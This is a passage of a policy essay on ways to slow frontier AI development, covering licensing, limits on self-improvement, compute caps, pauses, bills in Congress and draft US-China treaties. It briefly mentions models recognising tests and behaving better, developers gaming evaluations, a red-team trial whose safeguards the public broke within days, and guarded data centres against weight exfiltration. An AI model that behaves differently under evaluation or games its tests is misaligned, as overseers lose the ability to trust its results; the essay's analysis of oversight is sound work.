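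The critics are right about most safety work. A 2014 government statement on cybersecurity says that competitors may usually share technical information about threats, and companies could exchange warnings about misbehaving models similarly. Pacing needs an agreement about how fast to develop AI, which the statement does not cover. Congress could pass a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. A law that slowed every frontier developer would avoid the problem, and a law would do the same for shared safety standards.

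### Licences tied to safety tests

Under a licensing law, a developer may not train, use or release a model above some threshold until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe. In June, Amodei called for compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The principles for legislation in the November essay would also require developers to assess the risks before starting to train a new frontier model and before using one internally, and would let officials stop either.

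A licence slows development by the time that testing and repairs take. If it applies only to release, it delays public access to a model but not the company's own research, so it takes away little of the lead over China. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait as long for new models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Release licensing could therefore stay in place for years. A licence to train would reduce the lead more. If it added two months to each new model, and companies produced two generations a year, they would lose four months a year, and a seven-month lead would last about 21 months.

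Developers can evade a licence by training a model on material that resembles the test questions. The model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could define a risk report that a determined company could not game. A regulator would need enough money to hire good testers of its own. CAISI's budget is about $10 million, one-twentieth of what Anthropic is paying Accenture each year.

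Critics also fear that a licensing office would protect the companies it was meant to control. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. Strict rules would burden start-ups and developers of open-weight models most. Basing the threshold on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size would spare most start-ups, but the office would still decide which companies could compete at the frontier.

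Sacks would rely on product liability instead. Companies already face large claims if their products cause harm, and customers avoid models that misbehave. This works for ordinary accidents. But Amodei's example of a swarm that takes over the internet involves hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, more than some AI companies could pay, and a company's losses stop at bankruptcy. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, which seems better than relying on only one of them.

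### Limits on automated AI research

The most original of the November principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait. Human researchers would use the time to study the new model. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which staff may still use a model for safety and security research if they have confirmed it is safe for internal use.

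A simple calculation shows what such a wait would do. Suppose that the next model takes W days of research at the speed the company manages with its old model, and that the new model makes research s times as fast. If the company has to wait w days before using the new model, the next generation takes

w + (W − w) / s days,

which is w × (1 − 1/s) days longer than it would take without the wait. The table assumes that W is 180 days.

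| Research speed with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 5 times | 36 days | 47 days | 84 days | 108 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

If a new model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays the next generation by a week. A 90-day wait matters much more when research is ten times as fast, because each generation then takes at least three months. The limit therefore slows development little while automated research is weak and most when the danger Amodei describes is greatest, which makes it better designed than a flat cap.

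A company could get around the limit by improving its models in many small updates without ever declaring a new generation. It could also describe research on reliability as safety work, although reliable agents are also better at AI research. Unless the law prohibited it, the company could use a competitor's newest model while it waited to use its own. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, because they would see which models the researchers were using.

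The wait would become hard to sustain once Chinese models could also speed up research tenfold, because a Chinese company with no wait would go through five generations in the time an American company took for one. Given the present American lead, Chinese models might reach that point within six to nine months of American ones, or sooner if someone stole a model. The United States could start such a limit alone, but would probably need China to adopt something similar within a year of the limit becoming important.

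### Caps on training compute

*Keep the Future Human* proposes a conditional cap on training compute. A government can enforce a cap like this on its own territory by fairly ordinary means, because the largest training runs take place in a few data centres whose owners have a lot to lose.

A cap slows progress without stopping it. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the estimated size of the largest training runs grew 25-fold in about two years, or fivefold a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 5r. A cap at the size of today's largest run removes the five and leaves the r, so the share of the old speed that remains is

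log r / log 5r.

Progress would continue at about 59% of its old speed with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, and at 41% with the older estimate of threefold. A seven-month lead over a country that carried on at full speed would last about 17 months in the first case and 12 in the second. These figures assume that the cap counts post-training as well as original training, and that it does not slow the discovery of better algorithms, though it might, since testing new methods at scale takes a lot of compute.

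Companies could respond by letting finished models run for longer or by splitting training into runs that look separate. A broader limit would cap the total compute that a company may use for development. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months, as ChinaTalk's figures suggest, each halving would shorten the American lead by a little over three months. American companies could give up half their compute and probably stay ahead, but giving up three-quarters would take six and a half months off their lead, which is most of it. This loss would occur only once, provided that the ratio of compute between the two countries then stayed the same.

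### Pauses and data-centre moratoriums

A pause on frontier training is simpler than the other limits, but it uses up the United States' lead over China fastest. If the United States paused alone, pressure to resume would build well before China caught up. During the pause, companies could still improve their existing models, run small experiments and stockpile chips.

When a pause ended, developers could use the compute and better algorithms they had accumulated during it. If the compute available for the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms kept improving tenfold, the first run after a one-year pause would have 50 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Researchers would face in one jump the progress they had hoped to study gradually. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, made a related argument in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.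 Belrose also argued that alignment research depends on access to advanced models and that a pause would shift development to less careful countries. The argument about access is weaker now because current models already give researchers plenty to study, but the argument about the jump is still strong. A government could reduce the jump by limiting chip purchases during the pause or by raising a cap on training compute gradually afterwards.

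A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how far an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. Nobody can calculate that with any confidence, but if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, even a few months' delay would mean many people die who could have been saved. Supporters of a pause have to argue that it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh this loss.

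A moratorium on new data centres would work less well, though it may be easier to pass. Jasmine Sun, a writer on the same programme, observed that many Americans were alarmed about data centres before they paid attention to the Hugging Face attack. But a moratorium would leave existing data centres running. Owners could install better chips, and companies could move chips from serving customers to training, so ordinary users would run short of computing power before frontier developers did. New construction would move abroad, perhaps to places where American officials would find it harder to monitor how the chips are used. A country that expects to need inspections later has reason to keep data centres at home.

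The ability to slow down is still valuable. In the 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic that year, divides the problem into three capacities: building more capable systems safely, judging how dangerous the next step is, and holding back when that step is too dangerous ("capability restraint"). The first two are of limited use without the third. A developer that knew exactly how dangerous its next model was might still build it because a competitor otherwise would. If safety research goes well, though, a society that can restrain AI development may rarely need to.

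This argument supports having the ability to slow or stop AI development, but it doesn't settle when to use it. People who think governments will misuse any power to stop AI development can accept most of the argument and still refuse to build that power. A blunt moratorium also falls short by this argument, because a useful restriction would slow the most dangerous work and leave most uses of AI alone.

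### Limits that each side can leave

The United States and China could each adopt a limit on the understanding that the other would do the same, and either could withdraw after giving notice. Each would enforce the limit on its own companies, so neither would have to admit inspectors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements with China in four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. According to the article, the comparison is weak because satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

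Without inspection, each government would depend on outside evidence, which would probably reveal a large, long violation but miss a small one. China has reason to want better evidence than the United States does. If both countries stopped, China would need months of secret work to catch up, so the United States would have some time to notice, but any secret American work would immediately increase a lead that China already resents.

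The New Indian Express also applies a mathematical model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leading country pauses and the other sprints to catch up. According to the article, Amodei expects this outcome and plans to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the second country stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a shortage of chips does not increase that fear. This supports sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, but export controls still give the United States more time if China decides to race anyway.

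China's first reaction to Amodei's plan was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An American law that had already slowed American companies would answer that charge better than another essay. The law could lapse on a set date unless China had adopted a similar limit. This would give Beijing something to lose and reassure Congress that the United States would not slow down alone for long.

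Such a bargain would be fragile, because either side could leave if it suspected cheating, wanted leverage in a trade dispute or elected a new leader. A notice period of several months would help only if companies could not start large training runs until it expired. The bargain would still be worth trying, because even a year of mutual restraint is roughly the low end of the extra time that Amodei wants.

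### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

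Whether the ban would work depends heavily on the list of precursors. If the ban applied only after proof of superintelligence, officials would act too late, but a broad list would include systems that millions of people already use. A November article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, makes the second objection. In the same month, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most existing products alone, but AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so Congress would have to define how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

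The full Act has very little chance of becoming law soon. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. AI legislation has better prospects under the new Democratic majority, according to Punto Informatico, but President Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The narrower ban has somewhat better prospects, because it concerns the same danger as Amodei's speed limit. A bill that required a waiting period and outside evaluators could attract both supporters and opponents of a ban. Trump's opposition to slowing down would still be the main obstacle. The bill's supporters would also have to agree on whether it should override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, while many companies would prefer a single national standard. A bill that replaced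 state laws with weak federal rules could leave AI development less restricted than it is now.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Governments that will not accept an immediate limit might agree to one that takes effect only if AI becomes dangerous enough. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control, and their AI safety institutes would judge when that had happened. In the 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten add a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits. A network of these institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

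A conditional treaty would limit AI development only if a stated condition were met. Its main attraction is that people who doubt the danger lose little by signing, because they expect the condition never to be met. But the treaty needs auditors whom both the United States and China trust, and moderate political will is not enough to secure them. The two countries could start by each passing its own law with the same trigger.

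A trigger is of little use unless governments can act on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines chip tracking and export controls with limits built into the hardware, such as a cap on a chip's operations or a licence without which the chip will not run. The hardware would take years to develop and spread. Until then, a government could write an emergency order in advance, name the data centres it covers and practise carrying it out.

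Choosing the trigger is harder. A serious accident would be hard to deny but might come too late. A compute threshold is clear but only weakly indicates danger. A test of whether a model can automate AI research comes closest to what governments fear, but companies would dispute the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some people would see this as the moment to stop, while others would reasonably object that code is a poor measure of progress. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

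Using several tests does not remove the problem. Suppose that each of two independent tests catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. If governments stop a model only when both tests flag it, they will miss 36% of dangerous models and stop 1% of safe ones. If they stop a model when either test flags it, they will miss 4% of dangerous models but stop 19% of safe ones. Governments will often act too late under the first rule, and companies will fight the second because it stops more safe models.

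It also matters who decides whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's old pause commitment was a kind of trigger, and the company set the thresholds, judged whether it had reached them and then removed the consequence. A trigger in law would be harder to remove, but a government under pressure could still tell its officials to find that the condition had not been met. If the United States and China both had to agree that the condition had been met, either could block a pause, but if one could decide alone, it could use that power to stop its rival.

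Governments could limit the harm from a false alarm by starting with a short pause. If a model triggered either test, the developer would stop training a successor for, say, 60 days while independent evaluators examined the model. Development would then resume unless officials published their reasons for extending the pause. A mistake would delay a company by two months, which it could probably bear, and officials could take a closer look at a model without first proving that it was catastrophic.

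## The full treaty, and what high political will must supply

A country that limits AI by law cannot be sure its rivals have done the same, and its next government can repeal the law. A full treaty would bind both the United States and China and let each check the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues wrote their fifteen-article draft as an example for governments to renegotiate. They expect its contents to be split among several agreements in practice.

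In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. Congress would also have to pass laws applying the treaty to companies, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Winning that much support would be hard because almost everyone with a stake in AI would lose something.

### What each part costs, and who pays

The draft's central rule bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. AI companies could keep selling the models they have but could not build stronger ones, so investors who paid for future models would lose a lot of money. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would hurt financial markets and that the United States would give up its lead.

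Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and they could not take data away. A US president would still have to explain to an American company why a Chinese official may read its code and stop its project. Universities and start-ups would bear much of the burden of getting approval, since sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

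Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely. Armies and intelligence agencies also own clusters of this size. Under the draft, they would get less intrusive monitoring but no general exemption. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. American owners might then demand compensation under the Constitution. At the 2025 price of an H100, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be worth roughly $600 billion.

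Chip makers would have to let inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and the two governments could cap yearly production. China would find this especially hard, because it is building a chip industry to escape American control and would have to open that industry to American inspectors. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

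Countries other than the United States and China would give up a say in the rules. These two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. Each could veto any decision, and together they could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. Two governments can act quickly, but India, Japan or France might reasonably ask why they should accept rules they cannot change. Scher and colleagues admit that powerful countries will join only if it suits their interests.

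Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's rule, each of the two powers would rely on its own intelligence agencies to find hidden sites in the other, and would have to decide how to interpret a veto. The veto probably makes it easier for both to sign, but it weakens inspections in the two countries where they matter most.

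### The ban on research

The draft forbids research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for spreading training across many sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. AI research for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

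American law has a precedent for restricting research in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on AI research would face a much stronger constitutional challenge, because universities all over the world teach machine learning and most of its methods are already public.

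Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to building frontier models. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A government could also pay them to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, which is small compared with the value of the chips.

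The ban would reach well beyond these people. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the main chip companies. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage" outside AI, which seems optimistic for chips because factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone processors. The line would also be hard to draw within AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable, so a cautious official might forbid work needed for alignment.

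### Whether the 2025 design is still enough

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, partly because they judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much. They warned that if this changed, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, although by August 2026 independent tests had not shown faster overall progress. It is therefore unclear whether current models have passed the point that worried Scher and colleagues, but they are close enough that a treaty drafted now should cover them.

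The 2025 text allows existing models to stay in general use. Monitors would mainly check that chips were running these models and not training new ones. A company could ask its best model to invent more efficient training methods, and the monitors would see ordinary inference. The research ban would make this illegal, but it would be hard to detect.

An AI system that does research also has to test its ideas, and the draft allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed could finish one such run in about four minutes, or more than 100,000 in a year. The draft counts a large search for the best training settings as a single run, which closes part of this gap, but separate tests of different ideas might still not need approval. A cap on each site's total training compute would close the gap better than a cap on each run.

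A related problem is that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained above the limit by mid-2025, and many had published weights that nobody can withdraw. The draft limits further training of these older models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could do that much training in two and a half to five months, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Memory is a bigger obstacle than time for the largest published models, though smaller ones would fit easily. The cluster's 1,280 gigabytes can barely hold the largest models, and training a model normally takes much more memory than running it.

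Better algorithms have also made the main limit less strict. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, an equally strict limit would now be about 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days in response, after which the Council would have to agree.

A treaty signed today would therefore need to specify which models may run, and keep those that are good at AI research away from most users. MIRI's original design mostly takes away future models, which few voters would miss, whereas a revised one might take away models that people use at work. Waiting would make this harder. If Chinese companies keep publishing weights and stay six to nine months behind American ones, less than a year after an American company builds a model that can automate AI research, anyone might be able to download a similar one.

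The MIRI Technical Governance Team is still studying these problems, and in August 2026 it published a project on what longer inference means for training thresholds. The team's original draft treaty explains well what a halt involves, but governments should no longer sign it unchanged.

### Countries that stay out, cheat or leave

The draft gives countries a practical reason to join. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders, who would have few other suppliers. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries without nuclear weapons access to nuclear power. The AI bargain would be fairer in one respect, since the United States and China would give up superintelligence too, although those two countries alone would decide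 when the ban ended.

If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The attacker would need credible evidence, use only proportionate force, publish its aims and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues say they spell this out because a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse less likely.

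The threat of attack is most believable against a small country. If China broke the agreement, an American strike on its data centres could start a nuclear war, whatever China had promised about retaliation. The Council is supposed to review each attack, but either power could veto a finding against itself. Enforcement between the two founders would depend mostly on each one's fear that if it resumed the race, the other would too.

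Secret projects pose a similar problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice any large project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be much harder to find. Their draft agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They also acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement and trying to build superintelligence first.

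Any member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could face attack if it resumed dangerous work. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine who would make the United States do so. The United States would hold five presidential elections over 20 years. If each had a 10% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the chance of at least one withdrawal would be 41%.

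Governments could make the treaty harder to leave. Scher and colleagues suggest installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, using chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or moving important hardware to a third country. Each option would make the treaty more durable but harder to sign, because each country would depend on its rivals to keep its computers running.

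### Designs that ask for less

Some plans try to reduce what states must give up by letting AI development continue or by promising an end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts a cap on training compute but focuses on how governments would get out of it. Finke assumes that China and NATO members sign, and that they cannot switch off each other's chips.

None of the eight earlier arrangements that Finke reviews specifies achievements that would end it. Such conditions are hard to set because the ones that are easiest to check provide the least evidence of safety. Anyone can see when five years have passed, but that does not show that AI has become safe. A period without accidents is also weak evidence, because the models that caused no accidents would be less capable than those that governments were about to permit. Someone who wanted to keep the limits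 could also stage an accident.

A test of safety research would be more informative but easier to get wrong. Finke describes one trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model on ten test cases. None succeeded on all ten, but several people did within five days when the researchers opened the challenge to the public. A government that had relaxed its limits after the first result would have acted too soon.

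Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits first and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, which member governments would then have to agree on. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could leave sooner with four months' notice, because somebody has already built a frontier data centre in about that time and members might need to respond if an outsider built one.

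A treaty with limits that expire would be much easier to sign than a halt of unlimited length, but it favours the government that is least worried about AI, which could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. Under MIRI's draft, the most worried member of the Council could keep the halt going by refusing every proposal to relax it. As a compromise, the cap could rise slightly in each year that governments failed to agree. The less worried government would then get some progress without ending the limits.

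The other prominent alternative is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal from July 2026 for a future with strong international cooperation. Greenblatt, who is one of its six authors according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, used "Plan A" more broadly in 2025, as a label for any such future.

Under the 2026 plan, companies keep training and selling models below the jointly raised ceiling until the pause in the mid-2030s. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

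*Introducing Plan A* explains that during the pause, enormous numbers of AI systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Around 2040, if people were very certain that the systems were aligned, governments would give the systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to set policy. Many voters would probably find giving AI systems that authority harder to accept than a ban on training.

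| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | AI Futures Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger models | Banned | Possible through better algorithms, under a compute cap | Allowed below a rising ceiling, then a pause |
| AI research | Ban on the most dangerous kinds | No ban | Openly published |
| Length | Unlimited | Five years, perhaps seven | Until about 2040 |
| Main answer to cheating | Sanctions, then force | Sanctions and loss of reputation | Audits and a threat to destroy computing power |

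The AI Futures Project would have companies publish their research. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would let outsiders spot frightening developments and call for a stop. But a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that published techniques might make open-weight models dangerous, and that nobody could withdraw the models or the techniques. MIRI's research ban avoids that danger but leaves the public knowing less about what remains possible.

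The two plans also differ in how much hidden chips matter. The 1.5% of chips that the AI Futures Project expects investigators to miss would come to about 300,000 today. A country with 100,000 H100s among those missed chips could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. Under a halt, that might put it ahead of everyone who had complied. If legal development continued, the secret project would have to overtake models trained on far more chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes a similar argument in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

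The scenario puts a secret project's chance of success below 10%. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. That holds if China values slowing America more than the progress it gives up at its own declared sites. But China would gain as much from signing and complying, so the objection is mostly about how the deal divides the benefits.

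Critics also doubt that the plan amounts to a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. This is a serious omission because the two governments would repeatedly have to agree on how far to raise the ceiling. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that verification can show whether a government is keeping its promise but cannot give it a reason to keep doing so. Each side must also trust the inspectors, their equipment and whoever settles disputes. This also applies to MIRI's draft.

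A rising ceiling would probably be easier to agree on than a halt, since companies and voters would keep getting better AI. It would be harder to administer, because officials would have to measure capability repeatedly as models improved. A government that trusts its tests and expects useful safety research from stronger models should prefer the AI Futures Project's rising ceiling. MIRI's halt is better if the government thinks a model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

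### State power, lost benefits and force

All these plans would let officials decide who may train a model, and MIRI's draft would also let them decide what scientists may publish. An official might use those powers against a political opponent or an out-of-favour company. Scher and colleagues recommend narrow legal powers, controls shared among countries, and openness as safeguards. Courts and a free press could enforce these in the United States but would do little to restrain the Chinese government, whose researchers would be under the same rules.

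The AI Futures Project's plan carries an additional danger, because the governments supervising AI development would eventually have access to systems as capable as the best human minds. One reader of its announcement expects that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the companies rather than leave it in private hands. A halt gives officials more control over research but denies them the most powerful tool for abusing that control. People who fear tyranny more than misaligned AI therefore have some reason to prefer a halt to a managed build-up.

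A long halt would give up the most benefits, although existing models and specialised medical AI would remain. *Introducing Plan A* points out that more capable AI might reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which would continue during a halt. Its author accepts a delay of decades but not centuries. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and the plan promises rapid growth in the 2030s.

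Even so, Kokotajlo estimates that Plan A would leave about a 15% chance of catastrophe, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Anyone who believes that figure and thinks a halt could last has a strong reason to choose the halt. But a halt that might collapse could be riskier than Plan A. For example, if a halt carried a 5% risk while it lasted but had a 40% chance of collapsing into a race with a 50% risk, the total risk would be 23%. That is worse than a managed build-up at 15%, unless the build-up is also likely to collapse.

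The case for using force is weakest against countries that never joined. A treaty can commit its members to accept an attack on their own territory, but it cannot remove the rights of countries that did not sign. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack. Scher and colleagues would extend this right to cover a training run, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. A country that did not believe in the danger would see the bombing of its data centre as aggression, and other countries might agree.

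A government that expected human extinction would probably use force even if the treaty did not mention it. The draft's conditions for using force are better than secret threats. But an independent body should judge the evidence before an attack, if there is time, because the Council reviews the attack afterwards and the governments most likely to attack sit on the Council.

### What governments could draft now

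Kokotajlo puts the chance that something like the 2026 plan happens at between 5% and 20%. If governments suddenly want a treaty, they may have to write it in weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks to reach the START treaty on nuclear weapons, signed in 1991. Most of the delay in such talks comes from disagreement over what each side will give up, which can't be settled by drafting in advance. But lawyers and engineers could prepare much of the rest beforehand without committing anyone.

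They could start with technical definitions. MIRI's draft leaves blanks for what counts as an AI chip, which factory equipment it covers and how inspectors would follow a chip from production to installation. It defines a training run and a cluster, but American and Chinese engineers should test those definitions on real data centres. Companies will look for ways around any rule that threatens their business, so it is better to find the loopholes before the definitions become law.

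The next most useful things to write are procedures, such as forms for declaring chips, rules for protecting company secrets, and lists of inspectors acceptable to both sides. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would also let officials test these procedures. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such preparation can make future agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. Harack also expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which is a good reason to leave such rules out of a first treaty.

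Each country could draft its own domestic law. The American law would have to specify who compensates chip owners, which court hears appeals and when an official may stop a scientist from publishing. Congress could debate the free-speech problem calmly now, whereas after a disaster it might accept almost any restriction. The law should expire unless Congress renews it, so that officials do not keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

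A draft treaty should leave some provisions open. Negotiators will need the latest evidence to choose the training limit, so the draft could contain a formula that lowers the limit as algorithms improve. It should also leave the membership of the Council blank, because the offer of a seat may persuade another country to join. China might ask for an end to some export controls in return for signing, and only the two governments can settle that.

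The exit conditions are worth drafting early, even though nobody can yet define safe superintelligence. Experts from both countries could at least agree on who would judge the evidence, what access those judges would need and what would happen if they disagreed. A government is more likely to accept a severe limit if it knows how the limit might end.

Someone would have to keep the text up to date. MIRI's draft needed new rules for inference within about a year of publication, and a treaty left unrevised for three years could be useless. The US government could ask a small office to revise its version every six months, and scholars in both countries could compare drafts unofficially. Publishing the general design would let critics improve it, though the government should keep the start date of its chip count secret.

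## Whether early steps lead to larger ones: evidence from earlier agreements

Drafting a treaty in advance is worthwhile only if governments eventually want one. People who favour incident channels, reporting rules and shared tests often expect these steps to make a treaty more likely. Sceptics fear that governments will take the small steps and stop there. Governments have worked towards large restrictions in small steps several times since the 1960s, with very mixed results.

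### How a small step can help or get in the way

According to *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010), international agreements usually begin weak and become stricter as governments agree on the problem, learn which rules work and come to trust the institutions. For example, countries disagreed in 1979 about how serious acid rain was, so their convention on air pollution provided for monitoring and research rather than emission cuts. The research later helped persuade them to accept detailed limits. Governments also adopted voluntary rules on exports of hazardous chemicals in the late 1980s and made them binding in 1998, which gives some reason to hope that voluntary promises on AI will become law.

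Trust can take a long time to develop. European countries adopted their human rights convention in 1950, took eight years to set up its court, and waited another ten for the court's first finding of a violation. The court had issued only nine judgments by 1970, but was issuing more than 1,500 a year by 2010. Bodansky and Diringer also warn that agreements can go backwards, sometimes because governments moved faster than domestic politics would allow.

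Some early measures create supporters for later ones. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) examines how California and Germany built up their climate policies. It finds that the obstacles to strict policy are high costs, powerful opponents, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will do nothing. A well-chosen early policy reduces at least one of these. German support for renewable energy made the technology cheaper and created companies that lobbied for climate policy. California's air-quality agency, founded in the 1960s, built up the expertise and trust that the state later needed for its carbon market. But such progress is not automatic, Pahle says in *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's summary of the paper's 2018 version.

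The supporters of one step may oppose the next. Anecdotal evidence suggests that Germany's renewable energy companies have resisted stricter carbon pricing because it might replace the subsidies they depend on. Early steps can also relieve public pressure, give false assurance or lock in a weak standard. Pahle and colleagues point out that when pollution rules exempt older plants, the exemptions are hard to remove later. An AI law that exempted all existing chips could have the same problem.

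A strong agreement that follows a weak one may have other causes. To show that one step led to another, Pahle and colleagues would require evidence of an obstacle, an explanation of how the earlier step helped remove it, and a stricter policy that followed as a result. Few of the well-known examples from arms control meet all three requirements.

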